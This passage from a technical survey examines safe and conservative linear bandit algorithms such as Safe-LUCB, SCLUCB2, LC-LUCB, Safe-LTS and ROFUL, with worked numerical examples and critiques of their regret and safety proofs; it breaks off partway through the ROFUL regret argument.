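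SCLTS looks much better in the simulations of Moradipari and colleagues than in this calculation. On the running example's problem, it began with conservative actions that earned about 0.475, moved to better ones within the first 3,000 rounds, and never fell below the floor. A separate plot of the first 1,000 rounds shows the number of baseline plays growing roughly logarithmically.

These runs cannot have used the printed eigenvalue test with the stated constants. β_t is at least 1 for any δ, so the threshold is at least 69, but 3,000 conservative rounds can raise λ_min to at most 15. The code may have ended the conservative phase as soon as the estimated safe set was nonempty, which would take fewer than 100 rounds here, ignoring noise. That rule is just as safe, because the learner still plays only certified actions, but the regret proof doesn't cover it, since x* may not yet be in the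 set.

In the comparison, averaged over 100 runs with α = 0.2, SEGE's regret grew faster at the start and varied much more from problem to problem. A larger α gave SCLTS lower regret. The SCLUCB experiments replaced the confidence ellipsoid with a region based on a different norm, which makes the optimistic search easier. These results are evidence that certified safe sets combined with optimism or sampling can work well, but they don't test the log T theorem.

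### What the user has to know in advance

NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Moradipari and colleagues objected to the number of constants that the method takes as known: S, L, R, r_l, r_h and limits on the baseline's gap to the best action. One reviewer asked how wrong values would affect the algorithm. The proofs give a partial answer:

- If S is too small, both the conservative action and the confidence ellipsoid can be unsafe. Values of R or L that are too small make the ellipsoid too narrow, so the learner may certify unsafe actions.
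- If r_l is too high, ρ can be too large. An error in r_h matters less, because ρ = αr_l/(S + r_l) would already be safe.
- If κ_l is too high, safety is unaffected, but the learner may leave the conservative action before x* is available, and the regret bound no longer holds.

A cautious user can therefore choose a large S and a small κ_l, but both choices lengthen the conservative phase.

Another reviewer pointed out that the paper's summary of the bound has κ_l in the denominator, which would make it infinite at κ_l = 0, a value the paper allows. The theorem has κ_l + αr_l there and stays finite. The same reviewer questioned the assumption that the action set contains the unit ball. The mixtures may not be available in a very thin action set, and rescaling the features to make the set rounder would also change S and the other constants.

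The meta-review of the paper by Moradipari and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about the applications. A clinical trial usually compares a few treatments, and its aim is to find the best safe one quickly rather than to keep regret low. With so few treatments, the conservative action is also unavailable unless doctors can give any blend of the baseline and a random alternative. Khezeli and Bitar have such blends in mind, since an action in their clinical example is a combination of treatments.

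### An unknown baseline reward or a separate constraint

When the baseline's reward is unknown, SCLTS2 tests a new action's worst case against the baseline's best case, so uncertainty about the baseline also counts against x*. The best action is sure to pass when

κ_l + αr_l ≥ 2β_t w_t(x*) + 2(1 − α)β_t w_t(x_b),

and bounding both widths by L/√λ_min(V_t) multiplies the old threshold by (2 − α)². Moradipari and colleagues conclude that not knowing the reward costs only this constant factor.

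In the example, the factor is 3.24, which raises the threshold from about 200 to about 650. But SCLTS2 must also use a smaller ρ. Without a specific upper limit on the baseline's reward, the only limit available is the general one of 1, so ρ is αr_l/(S + 1), or 0.05. Each conservative round then gives 44% less information. Together, the two changes multiply the leading term of the bound by 5.8. A user who doesn't know the baseline's reward is also unlikely to know its gap to the best action. Setting κ_l to zero raises the leading term from about 520,000 rounds to three million.

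SCLTS-BF (for "bandit feedback") handles a floor on a second measured quantity instead of on reward. It uses the ellipsoid for μ* to check that actions are safe, and draws its sample from around the centre of the ellipsoid for θ*. The rest is the same, except that the constrained quantity replaces reward in ρ and k_t. If this quantity is at least q_l for the baseline and at least ν_l higher for x* than for the baseline, x* exceeds the floor by at least ν_l + αq_l.

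Moradipari and colleagues assume that ν_l is at least zero, but their proof works for any ν_l above −αq_l. Suppose the baseline scores 0.5, the floor is 0.4 and x* scores 0.45. Then x* still exceeds the floor by 0.05, and the learner can eventually certify it, although the threshold rises to about 4,600. If x* scores exactly 0.4, no amount of data is sure to certify it. If it scores less, it isn't allowed at all, and the regret bound then compares the learner with an action it may not play. The algorithm remains safe in both cases, but a regret guarantee needs a different proof. (The printed bound for SCLTS-BF also measures the loss in conservative rounds by the gap in the constrained quantity, where it should use the gap in reward.)

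### Sharing data between learners

Because conservative rounds give so little information, learners with similar problems have good reason to pool their data. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (Lin and Moothedath, 2024) extends SCLUCB to M learners that exchange data through a server. The learners' problems may involve different features, but a feature that appears in several problems has the same coefficient in each. For example, a film service and a television service might share some of the features that predict what viewers like.

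In DiSC-UCB, each learner certifies and chooses actions as in SCLUCB, using its own data and everything received at the last exchange. A learner triggers a new exchange when the growth of log det V_t since the last exchange, multiplied by the number of rounds since then, exceeds a threshold. This limits total communication to order M^1.5 d³, regardless of the number of rounds.

The regret bound is of order d√(MT), up to logarithmic factors, whereas M separate learners would have total regret of order dM√T. Sharing data reduces the bound by a factor of √M, which is 10 for 100 learners. This is expected because M learners that share data for T rounds collect about as much information on the common parameter as one learner would in MT rounds.

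The theorem doesn't fully establish this saving. It bounds the number of conservative rounds by order √(MT), so the log T count is lost, and the bound comes with the condition

MT ≤ (2β/(αr_l))² − λ,

where β is the ellipsoid's radius in the last round that isn't conservative. With d = 2, δ = 0.01 and the running example's α and r_l, the right-hand side allows about 16,000 observations in total, or 1,600 rounds for each of ten learners. Since β² grows only logarithmically, the condition fails for long runs, which are the ones a rate in T is meant to describe.

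Lin and Moothedath's safety guarantee also has a problem. They state it for the actual context of each round, such as the patient's condition, but the learners see only a probability distribution over possible contexts. Their proof assumes that an action below the floor in the actual context must also be below it on average, which is not always true. Suppose an action earns 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in another, and both are equally likely. Its average of 0.5 meets a floor of 0.4, but the action falls below the floor in half of the rounds. The proof therefore supports a floor on the average over contexts, which is a weaker guarantee for each patient.

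In experiments on synthetic data, MovieLens film ratings and LastFM listening data, DiSC-UCB did better than the other algorithms tested. A comparison with SCLTS on synthetic data used only one learner, so it did not measure the value of sharing between learners.

In a later paper, the tasks need not have any coefficients in common. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, assume that the parameter of each task m has the form

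θ_m = Bw_m,

where B is an unknown d × r matrix common to all M tasks and w_m is a short vector of r numbers. With d = 100, M = 100 and r = 2, the learner has to estimate about 400 numbers instead of 10,000.

The Safe-AltGDmin algorithm divides the run into a few phases of increasing length. In the first phase, which lasts √T rounds, every task plays a mixture of its baseline and random exploration. The algorithm then estimates B and the vectors w_m in turn, using gradient steps for B and least squares for each w_m. In every later phase, each task plays the greedy action for the latest estimate. A run of 10,000 rounds has four phases, which end after rounds 100, 1,000, about 3,160 and 10,000.

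The saving in data is the most convincing benefit. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of noise, each later phase needs about (d + r)r observations in total and about r + log M + log d per task. In the example, the per-task requirement is the larger of the two when summed over all tasks, at about 1,100 observations. Estimating each task separately would take at least 10,000.

Unlike SCLUCB, the learner does not check its greedy actions against a lower limit. These actions are safe if the estimation error is small compared with the margin κ_l + αr_l, which the theorem guarantees only when each phase has enough data. The required amounts depend on unspecified constants and on properties of the unknown parameter matrix. If a phase is too short, no test stops the learner from playing an unsafe action.

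Lin and Moothedath give a regret bound of order √(rMT), compared with dM√T for separate learners. This comparison treats the largest singular value of the parameter matrix, which also appears in the bound, as a constant. If every θ_m has at least some fixed length, this singular value grows at least like √(M/r), and the bound becomes at least of order M√T. The bound then grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks M, rather than like √M, and the possible saving over separate learning is a factor of about d.

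Even the √T in this bound depends on a doubtful step. The proof bounds the estimation error in later phases by a constant, then gets √T by treating the actions as independent Gaussian vectors, so that errors in different rounds mostly cancel. But greedy actions depend on the estimates, so they are not independent. Regret also cannot cancel across rounds, because the loss in a round is never negative. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption is restrictive after the first phase and leave removing it to future work.

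In experiments on synthetic data and MovieLens ratings, Safe-AltGDmin met the constraint and outperformed a Thompson sampling method run separately on each task. The synthetic rewards had a noise variance of only 10^−6, so a few observations were enough for accurate estimates. With noisier rewards, the first phase would have to be longer, and the greedy actions after it would be more likely to fall below the floor.

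## Unknown limits that are not measured: exploring first

Unlike a floor on reward, a limit on a separate quantity may leave the best action no margin of safety, and the problem is harder if the learner does not measure that quantity. Amani and colleagues study this case for applications such as electricity pricing, where a company must keep the grid within its operating limits while it learns how customers respond. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, explores at random for a fixed number of rounds and then chooses actions optimistically. Its regret is of order √T log T if the best allowed action lies inside the limit by a known amount, and T^(2/3) log T otherwise.

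### The two phases

The requirement is

⟨Bx_t, θ*⟩ ≤ τ  for every t,

where the learner knows B and τ > 0 and has to infer the cost from the rewards. (Amani and colleagues minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, which only changes signs.) Safe-LUCB works as follows.

1. For the first T' rounds, play random actions from the set where ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S, which the learner knows to be safe from the start.
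2. In each later round, compute the confidence ellipsoid from all the data so far. The estimated safe set contains every action with ⟨Bx, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(Bx) ≤ τ. Play the action in it with the highest plausible reward.

The random phase makes the estimate reasonably accurate in every direction. Let ω be the average amount that one exploratory round adds to V_t in the direction where it adds least. If T' is at least (8L²/ω) log(d/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

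λ_min(V_t) ≥ λ + ωT'/2  for every t > T'.

The proof works because the exploratory actions are independent of one another. Actions in the second phase depend on earlier results, so the analysis assumes only that they never reduce λ_min.

If B is invertible and the action set is large enough, the learner can explore with ω = τ²/(dS²‖B‖²), where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B stretches a vector.

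### Where the extra regret comes from

Let θ̃_t be the plausible parameter under which x_t looks best. The regret of a round in the second phase is

(⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ*⟩) + (⟨x*, θ*⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩).

The first bracket is the usual regret from learning. It is at most 2β_t w_t(x_t), as in linear UCB, and its sum over T rounds is of order d√T log T. Amani and colleagues call the second bracket the regret of safety. It can be positive only while x* is outside the estimated safe set, by the linear UCB argument.

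To bound it, Amani and colleagues shrink x* towards the origin until the result is certainly in the estimated safe set. The highest plausible cost of αx* is at most

α(τ − Δ + 2β_t w_t(Bx*)),

where Δ is the safety gap. The factor 2 appears because the estimated cost of x* can be too high by β_t w_t(Bx*), and the safety check then adds the same amount again. The action αx* earns a fraction α of the best reward. Since rewards are at most 1, the regret of safety is at most 1 − α for the largest α between 0 and 1 that keeps this cost within τ.

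### A known positive gap

The learner can take α = 1 once 2β_t w_t(Bx*) ≤ Δ. Since w_t(Bx*) is at most ‖B‖L/√λ_min(V_t), the eigenvalue bound shows that it is enough to explore for

T' = 8L²‖B‖²β_T²/(ωΔ²) − 2λ/ω

rounds, or for (8L²/ω) log(d/δ) rounds if that is longer. β_T² grows like log T, so the exploration phase is of order log T/Δ². From then on x* is always in the estimated safe set, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

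Regret(T) ≤ 2T' + 2β_T √(2d(T − T') log(2TL²/(d(ωT' + 2λ)))).

The second term has the same order as the regret of linear UCB, so for large T the limit does not worsen the rate. The exploration phase can still be long, since its length grows at least like d², as it does for SCLUCB. Intersecting each confidence ellipsoid with all the earlier ones would make T' independent of T, because an action certified once would stay certified.

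The algorithm requires Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, as an input. As with κ_l in SCLTS, a value that is too low only lengthens exploration, but if the value is too high, the √T regret guarantee no longer holds, although the algorithm remains safe.

The theorem assumes a convex action set. On such a set, any guarantee for Δ > 0, including this one, applies only when the limit does not change the best achievable reward. A positive gap is much more natural for a finite list of actions, because the best allowed action will rarely lie exactly on the limit. Amani and colleagues extend the result to finite lists, provided that at least one available action satisfies ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S in every round.

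### A gap that is zero or unknown

The required exploration grows like 1/Δ² as Δ shrinks. At Δ = 0, no finite amount is enough, because any remaining uncertainty can put the highest plausible cost of x* over the limit.

With Δ = 0, the bound on the regret of safety becomes

1 − α ≤ 2β_t w_t(Bx*)/τ ≤ 2β_T ‖B‖L/(τ√(λ + ωT'/2))

per round. Over T rounds this is of order T/√T', while exploration itself costs up to 2T'. Short exploration leaves a large loss in every later round, and long exploration is expensive in itself. The best balance is

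T' = (‖B‖Lβ_T T/(τ√(2ω)))^(2/3),

where the two costs together come to about 6T'. They are of order T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), slightly better than the T^(2/3) log T that Amani and colleagues state. The bound holds for any gap, so a user who does not know Δ can rely on it too.

In the running example with the limit of 0.5, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 100,000 exploratory rounds and a regret bound of about 575,000. A learner that played the origin in every round would have a regret of 596,000, so the guarantee is barely better than not learning.

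The algorithm would do much better than that. Ignoring noise, the learner would choose (0.467, 0.884) right after exploring, which gives a reward of 0.587 instead of 0.596. Most of the regret would come from the exploration phase, which adds about 0.6 per round. Even if the learner did not improve after exploring, total regret would be about 68,000. Exploring for only 10,000 rounds would reduce this to about 33,000.

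It is not known whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(2/3). Amani and colleagues prove no lower bound, but the example suggests that the rate is not just a weakness of the proof. Near the best allowed action, (0.5, 0.866), the learner can estimate the combination 0.5θ₁ + 0.866θ₂ from its rewards, but the cost depends on θ₁ alone. To learn θ₁ separately, it has to play clearly different actions, each of which loses a fixed amount of reward. After N such rounds it knows θ₁ to within about 1/√N, and it must stay about that far inside the limit from then on. Its regret is then of order N + T/√N, the same trade-off as before.

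The difficulty depends on B. If B were a multiple of the identity, every reward would also be a measurement of the cost. Measuring the cost directly has a similar effect, because playing an action then shows how close it is to the limit. For the setting with direct cost measurements, Hutchinson and colleagues list several methods with regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, even when the gap is zero.

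### The two rates after a million rounds

At T = 1,000,000, T^(2/3) is ten times √T, but the actual bounds can be much closer. Suppose the limit in the running example is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The best action is then (0.78, 0.62), with a safety gap of 0.119. The table compares a learner that knows this gap with one that must allow for a gap of zero.

| | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory rounds, T = 1,000,000 | 89,000 | 46,000 |
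| Regret bound, T = 1,000,000 | 192,000 | 283,000 |
| Exploratory rounds, T = 100,000,000 | 97,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Regret bound, T = 100,000,000 | 403,000 | 6,260,000 |

After a million rounds, knowing the gap reduces the bound by only about a third. It also makes the exploration phase longer, because certifying x* takes more data than balancing the two parts of the regret. At 100 million rounds, the better rate makes the bound about 16 times lower.

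### Estimating the gap during the run

Amani and colleagues also propose GSLUCB to shorten exploration when the user does not know the gap. It initially sets the exploration length to the value for Δ = 0. After each exploratory round, it computes a lower confidence limit Δ_t on the gap. If Δ_t is positive, GSLUCB calculates the exploration length for a gap of Δ_t and starts the second phase once it has explored for that long. It never explores for longer than the Δ = 0 length.

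One valid choice of Δ_t is the smallest gap implied by any parameter in the confidence ellipsoid. This gap is hard to find in general because the best allowed action changes with the parameter. For a finite list of actions, GSLUCB does the following for each action i.

1. Keep the plausible parameters under which action i is safe.
2. Find the actions that are safe under all of those parameters.
3. Among the parameters from step 1, keep those under which action i earns at least as much as every action from step 2.
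4. Find the smallest distance between the cost of action i and the limit under the parameters that remain.

The smallest result over all actions is a lower bound on the true gap as long as θ* lies in the ellipsoid. In that case, θ* passes both filters when i is the best allowed action, so the true gap is one of the values compared.

GSLUCB has no regret analysis of its own. Amani and colleagues say that its worst case clearly matches Safe-LUCB's for Δ = 0. A full proof would also have to handle a stopping time that depends on the data, because the eigenvalue bound above assumes an exploration length fixed in advance. GSLUCB does not help in every run with a positive gap. In the example with limit 0.9 and a million rounds, exploration would take 89,000 rounds even if the gap were known exactly, so GSLUCB would stop exploring after 46,000 rounds, the length used when the gap is unknown.

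Amani and colleagues simulated 20 random problems with positive gaps and averaged the results. Each problem had 15 actions in four dimensions, and five of those actions came from the set that is safe from the start. GSLUCB had much lower regret than Safe-LUCB with Δ set to zero, and its regret was close to that of Safe-LUCB with the true gap. The experiment supports GSLUCB for short lists of actions, where the algorithm can compute Δ_t, but it does not test continuous action sets.

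A second simulation tested whether the random phase is necessary. The actions formed a square in the plane, and the run lasted 100,000 rounds. After 1,054 exploratory rounds, the estimated safe set contained the best action. Without exploration, the set still excluded that action after 50,000 rounds, and regret was much higher. The best action's cost was about −2.26, far below the limit of 0.9, so a large gap does not by itself make exploration unnecessary. An optimistic algorithm chooses actions only from the estimated safe set, and these may reveal little about the cost of actions outside it.

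### Exploring until the data are good enough

A learner can compute λ_min(V_t) from its own actions, so it doesn't have to fix the exploration length in advance. Moradipari and colleagues use this in SCLUCB2, which adapts their stage-wise algorithm SCLUCB to limits of this kind. The origin replaces the baseline as the known safe action, and the conservative action is

(τ/(‖B‖S)) ζ_t,

where ζ_t is the same kind of random vector as in SCLUCB. The cost of this action is at most τ for every θ* of length at most S. SCLUCB2 plays the optimistic action from the estimated safe set when

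λ_min(V_t) ≥ (2Lβ_t‖B‖/Δ)²,

and the conservative action otherwise. (The algorithm also checks that the estimated safe set is not empty, but this is unnecessary because the set always contains the origin.)

The threshold is the same condition that determines Safe-LUCB's exploration length, so x* is available in every optimistic round. The number of conservative rounds is of order log T and the total regret is of order √T log T, the same as for Safe-LUCB with a known gap. In practice, SCLUCB2 has the advantage of stopping exploration when the data are good enough and resuming it if β_t later becomes too large for them. In the example with limit 0.9, its test would first pass after about 27,000 rounds on average, compared with the 89,000 that Safe-LUCB fixes in advance. The reduction comes partly from dropping Safe-LUCB's allowance for unlucky draws and partly from conservative actions that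 provide more information per round.

SCLUCB2 depends on the gap Δ even more than Safe-LUCB does. Its threshold grows without bound as Δ approaches zero, so a user who cautiously entered a tiny value would get only conservative rounds. Safe-LUCB can fall back on the T^(2/3) rule, but Moradipari and colleagues explicitly do not cover the case Δ = 0.

### Adding privacy

The explore-first design also works for limits on several quantities at once. *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) studies actions that produce a vector of responses whose expected value must stay in a known set. Because of uncertainty, the learner must keep a margin ε from the edge of that set. The paper defines the set's *sharpness* as the largest distance from any of its points to the smaller set left after removing the margin. If the best response lies in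 a corner, the loss can be much larger than ε. In the plane, a 90° corner is 1.4ε from the smaller set, and a 30° corner is 3.9ε from it.

*The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) uses sharpness to study problems where the data must also stay private. A coordinator chooses an action for each of M agents, such as electricity customers, whose expected responses must together satisfy a limit. Unlike in Amani and colleagues' problem, the agents observe the constrained responses directly, with some noise. But each agent adds more noise before sending its response to the coordinator.

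The added noise provides local differential privacy. Whatever the agent's true response was, the probability of any given message changes by at most a factor e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. (This ε is a privacy level, not a margin, and a smaller value means more privacy.) For responses between −1 and 1, the method uses normal noise with standard deviation

σ = (2/ε)√(2 log(1.25/δ)).

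The coordinator then runs the same two phases as Safe-LUCB, with R replaced by √(R² + σ²) in the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. The wider ellipsoid keeps the actions safe but shrinks the estimated safe set. For a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, regret is of order T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) with or without privacy. Privacy raises the constant, which grows like (R² + σ²)^(1/3) if all agents use the same noise.

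For example, with R = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, σ is about 6.2 and the constant grows by a factor of about 16. Because regret per round falls only as T^(−1/3), reaching the same bound on it would take nearly 4,000 times as many rounds.

Zibaie and colleagues also show how to divide privacy among the agents under a cap on the regret constant, so that no agent can have more privacy unless another has less. Each agent's total noise level, √(R² + σ_m²), is proportional to the room that the shared limit leaves for that agent's response. Agents under tighter limits therefore get less privacy, which may be hard to justify to customers on a congested part of the grid.

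In simulations with three agents and 30,000 rounds, this allocation had the lowest average regret among the six ways of assigning three noise levels, and the reverse assignment had the highest. However, the simulations used δ = 0.9, which guarantees almost no privacy. With δ = 0.01, the noise would be nearly four times as large. The privacy guarantee also covers each response separately, so the coordinator can still learn an agent's average behaviour over many rounds, as it must to choose good actions.

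## Unknown limits measured with noise: matching optimism to caution

Safe-LUCB's regret is much higher when the best action lies on the limit, because it never measures the cost. A learner that observes both the reward and a noisy measurement of the cost, ⟨x_t, μ*⟩, after each round can achieve regret of order d√T log T with no exploration phase, even if the safety gap Δ is zero. It still can't certify that the best action is safe, so it plays actions slightly inside the limit. Extra optimism about reward keeps it from settling on a mediocre action that is easy to certify.

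### Shrinking the best action

Amani and colleagues shrank x* towards the origin to bound Safe-LUCB's regret. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues added the step that makes the exploration phase unnecessary in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019). The argument is simplest when the safe action is the origin, which makes the slack τ.

The learner estimates μ* by least squares, using the same matrix V_t as for reward. An action passes the safety check if its highest plausible cost, ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x), is at most τ. As in the analysis of Safe-LUCB, the highest plausible cost of x* is at most τ + 2β_t w_t(x*). Multiplying an action by γ multiplies its highest plausible cost by γ. The shrunk action γx* therefore passes if

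γ = τ / (τ + 2β_t w_t(x*)).

Compared with x*, the shrunk action loses a reward of

(1 − γ)⟨x*, θ*⟩ = γ · 2β_t w_t(x*) · ⟨x*, θ*⟩/τ.

The loss is proportional to the uncertainty about x*, and so is the bonus that an optimistic algorithm adds to reward. Let the learner multiply the usual bonus by a factor φ ≥ 1 and rank actions by ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + φβ_t w_t(x). Since the reward estimate can be too low by at most β_t w_t(x), the score of γx* is at least

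γ⟨x*, θ*⟩ + (φ − 1)γβ_t w_t(x*).

This is at least ⟨x*, θ*⟩ whenever

φ ≥ 1 + 2⟨x*, θ*⟩/τ.

Both γ and w_t(x*) cancel, so one fixed φ works in every round, however little the learner knows. The action the learner plays scores at least as high as γx*, and hence at least ⟨x*, θ*⟩. The regret of the round is then at most (φ + 1)β_t w_t(x_t), and we can sum this bound over rounds using the elliptical potential lemma, as for linear UCB.

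In the running example with limit 0.5, the best allowed action is (0.5, 0.866), which earns 0.596. The learner doesn't know this value but can use the upper bound of 1, which gives φ = 5. Suppose V_t is 100 times the identity and β_t is 1.5. The highest plausible cost of x* is then at most 0.8, so γ is 0.625 and the shrunk action earns 0.373. The loss is 0.224, and the extra bonus is 0.375. When V_t has grown to 10,000 times the identity, the loss is 0.034 and the extra bonus is 0.057.

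After a million rounds, the regret bound is about 72,000, compared with a regret of 596,000 from always playing the origin. With φ = 1, as in linear UCB, the bound would be about 24,000, so two thirds of the 72,000 is due to the safety requirement. At 10,000 rounds, the bound is 5,600, only slightly below the 5,960 from always playing the origin.

The cancellation also explains why cost measurements matter. In Amani and colleagues' problem, the uncertainty about cost is β_t w_t(Bx*), while the reward bonus depends on w_t(x*). A learner can therefore estimate the reward of x* precisely but its cost poorly, in which case no fixed φ is large enough.

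### Why ordinary optimism gets stuck

The natural shortcut of running linear UCB on the estimated safe set with φ = 1 fails in the following example. Let the action set consist of two line segments from the origin, one to A = (1, 0) and one to B = (0, 1). Let θ* = (0.5, 0.8), μ* = (0, 0.1) and τ = 0.1. The best action is B, which earns 0.8 and lies exactly on the limit.

Suppose the learner starts with A. It has no data on B, so both estimates for B are zero and w_t(B) = 1. The longest step towards B that passes the safety check is 0.1/β_t, and the highest plausible reward of that step is (0.1/β_t) × β_t = 0.1. Any small step towards A scores more than 0.1 as soon as the data show that A earns something. If we ignore noise, the learner never tries B and loses at least 0.3 every round.

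With φ = 1 + 2/0.1 = 21, the score of the step towards B is 2.1. The learner first extends its safe steps along A, which takes about 1,200 rounds. It turns to B roughly 200 rounds later, when the bonus on A has fallen far enough. The extra optimism prevents the permanent loss, but the learner still starts slowly when the limit is tight.

### A safe action other than the origin

A company's safe action is usually its current policy, with some cost c_0 < τ and reward r_0. Mixing x* with this action x_0 gives the same result with the slack τ − c_0 in place of τ, but one step needs more care because the uncertainty of a mixture does not simply scale with γ. LC-LUCB, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues for limits on every played action, uses the exact value of c_0 to treat the cost along x_0 as known, and estimates μ* only in the perpendicular directions. Mixing in x_0 scales the perpendicular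 part by γ, and the uncertainty of that part is never larger than w_t(x), so the reward bonus still covers the loss.

The algorithm sets

φ = 1 + 2(1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0),

where 1 is the highest possible reward, and plays the action in the estimated safe set with the highest ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + φβ_t w_t(x). With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ (φ + 1) β_T √(2dT log(1 + TL²/λ)).

(The printed theorem has φ instead of φ + 1. Its proof overlooks that the optimistic parameter and θ* can lie on opposite sides of the centre. The two confidence ellipsoids can also fail separately, so each should get δ/2.)

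A good safe action has both a high reward and a large slack, but the two can conflict. In the running example, (0.4, 0.3) has a reward of 0.32 but a slack of only 0.1, so φ is 14.6. The origin has zero reward, but its φ is 5. Starting from (0.4, 0.3) instead of the origin makes the regret bound 2.6 times as large.

If the learner doesn't know r_0 and c_0, it can play x_0 for a while to estimate them, and then estimate μ* in all directions. This warm-up adds regret of order

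log(T/δ) · max( (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0)², 1/(1 − r_0) ).

The slack is squared because the learner must estimate c_0 to within a fraction of the slack. For (0.4, 0.3) and a million rounds, that takes on the order of 1,800 plays, ignoring constants.

The regret proof requires the action set to be star-convex around x_0, meaning that it contains the whole segment from x_0 to every other action. Every convex set containing x_0 qualifies. So does a finite union of segments starting at x_0, which need not be convex and is much easier to compute with. The optimistic reward is convex along each segment, so its maximum lies either at x_0 or at the last point that passes the safety check, and the algorithm only has to compare these endpoints. On a general convex set, the search can be intractable, as it can for linear UCB.

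The method needs little change to handle several limits at once. The learner keeps one cost ellipsoid per limit, plays only actions that pass the check for every limit, and uses the smallest slack among the limits in φ.

### Limiting the average cost of a policy

LC-LUCB grew out of OPLB, which was introduced in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020). OPLB was designed for a weaker guarantee, that a policy (a probability distribution over actions) meets the limit on average. Each round takes these steps.

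1. Build a confidence ellipsoid of radius β_t for the cost and one of radius φβ_t for the reward.
2. Keep every policy whose average action has a highest plausible cost of at most τ.
3. Among these, choose the policy with the highest plausible reward under the wider reward ellipsoid.
4. Draw an action from the policy, play it and observe its reward and cost.

The shrunk action becomes a policy that plays the best policy with probability γ and x_0 otherwise. Such a mixture always exists, so the action set can have any shape as long as it contains x_0. With φ = 1 + 2/(τ − c_0) and probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

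(φ + 1)β_T √(2dT log(1 + TL²/λ)) + (2L(φ + 1)β_T/√λ) √(2T log(1/δ)).

The second term accounts for the random draw in step 4. In the running example, it adds 59,000 after a million rounds, bringing the bound to about 130,000. The later paper by Pacchiano and colleagues keeps the same formula but uses the smaller φ of LC-LUCB, which helps when the safe action already earns a good reward. This version needs r_0 as well as c_0.

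Step 3 is hard to compute in general, even on a finite bundle of segments. For K separate arms, however, it becomes a linear program that always has a solution with at most two arms, and the learner can find it by checking all pairs. The resulting algorithm, OPB, has regret of at most

φ · ( 2√(2KT log(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T log(2/δ) log(4KT/δ)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where φ uses the safe arm's reward and slack. This is a factor √K better than treating the arms as a linear bandit with K dimensions.

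Pacchiano and colleagues also extend OPLB to nonlinear rewards and costs. Widening the reward set does not necessarily cover uncertainty about cost in this setting, so the algorithm multiplies a policy's cost uncertainty by (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0) and adds it directly to the policy's score. The regret is still of order √T when both function classes are simple enough. The extension works only for limits on average cost, because a mixture of two policies always has a weighted average of their costs, whereas an action halfway between two others may not exist. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) describes mixing a policy with the baseline as a standard technique.

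### Safe-LTS: wider random draws

Safe-LTS, the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, gets its extra optimism from random draws. It applies when the action set is convex, closed and bounded and contains the origin. As in linear Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random vector η_t and sets θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t. It then plays the action with the highest ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩ among those that pass the safety check.

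Ordinary linear Thompson sampling needs η_t to reach length 1 in any given direction with at least a constant probability p. Safe-LTS needs it to reach φ = 1 + 2LS/τ, which is again 5 in the running example. The shrinking argument then shows that, with probability at least p, the played action's expected reward under θ̃_t is at least the true expected reward of x*.

Normal draws with standard deviation φ in each coordinate give a p of about 16% for any limit. The paper suggests φ as the *variance*, which is a poor choice because it makes p smaller, and the regret bound contains 1/p. With φ = 5, p would drop to 1.3%, and with a limit of 0.05, where φ = 41, it would be below one in a billion.

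For λ ≥ 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ (β_T + (1 + 4/p)g_T) √(2dT log(1 + TL²/λ)) + (4g_T/p) √((8TL²/λ) log(4/δ)),

where g_T = φβ_T √(cd log(c′d/δ′)), δ′ = δ/(6T), and β_T uses δ′ in place of δ. The constants c and c′ depend on the distribution of η_t and both equal 2 for normal draws. (The printed g_T has δ inside its logarithm, but the stated rate requires δ′.) The regret is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, the same as for linear Thompson sampling without a constraint.

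The constants in the bound are very large. In the running example, the bound is about 31 million at a million rounds and falls below the regret of always playing the origin only after several billion rounds. Most of this size comes from the factor 4/p and the long tails of the draws, which also inflate the bound for unconstrained Thompson sampling.

Like other Thompson sampling methods, Safe-LTS is easier to compute than the UCB methods if the original action set has a simple description. Pacchiano and colleagues argue that it may still be intractable, citing approximations in the Safe-LTS experiments, but those approximations were made to the UCB algorithms used for comparison.

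### ROFUL: choosing the direction first

LC-LUCB and Safe-LTS fix φ in advance from worst-case constants. ROFUL, the directional optimism algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, has no such factor. If the best action has a positive reward, it is always the longest safe action in its direction. The learner therefore has to find the right direction and then the greatest safe length in that direction. Each round has four steps.

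1. Form the *optimistic* set of all actions that may be safe, meaning those with ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ − β_t w_t(x) ≤ τ.
2. Find the action x̃_t in this set with the highest plausible reward, using the ordinary bonus.
3. Find the largest γ_t ≤ 1 for which γ_t x̃_t is certainly safe, either because it passes the usual check or because its length is at most τ/S.
4. Play γ_t x̃_t and observe its reward and cost.

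Only step 3 has to be cautious. In the example with two segments, the full action B stays in the optimistic set, so its bonus counts in full. If we ignore noise, ROFUL would try a short step towards B in the second round, whereas LC-LUCB would take about 1,400 rounds to get there.

The regret proof is short. As long as the ellipsoids hold, x* is in the optimistic set, so the highest plausible reward of x̃_t is at least ⟨x*, θ*⟩. The regret of the round is therefore at most

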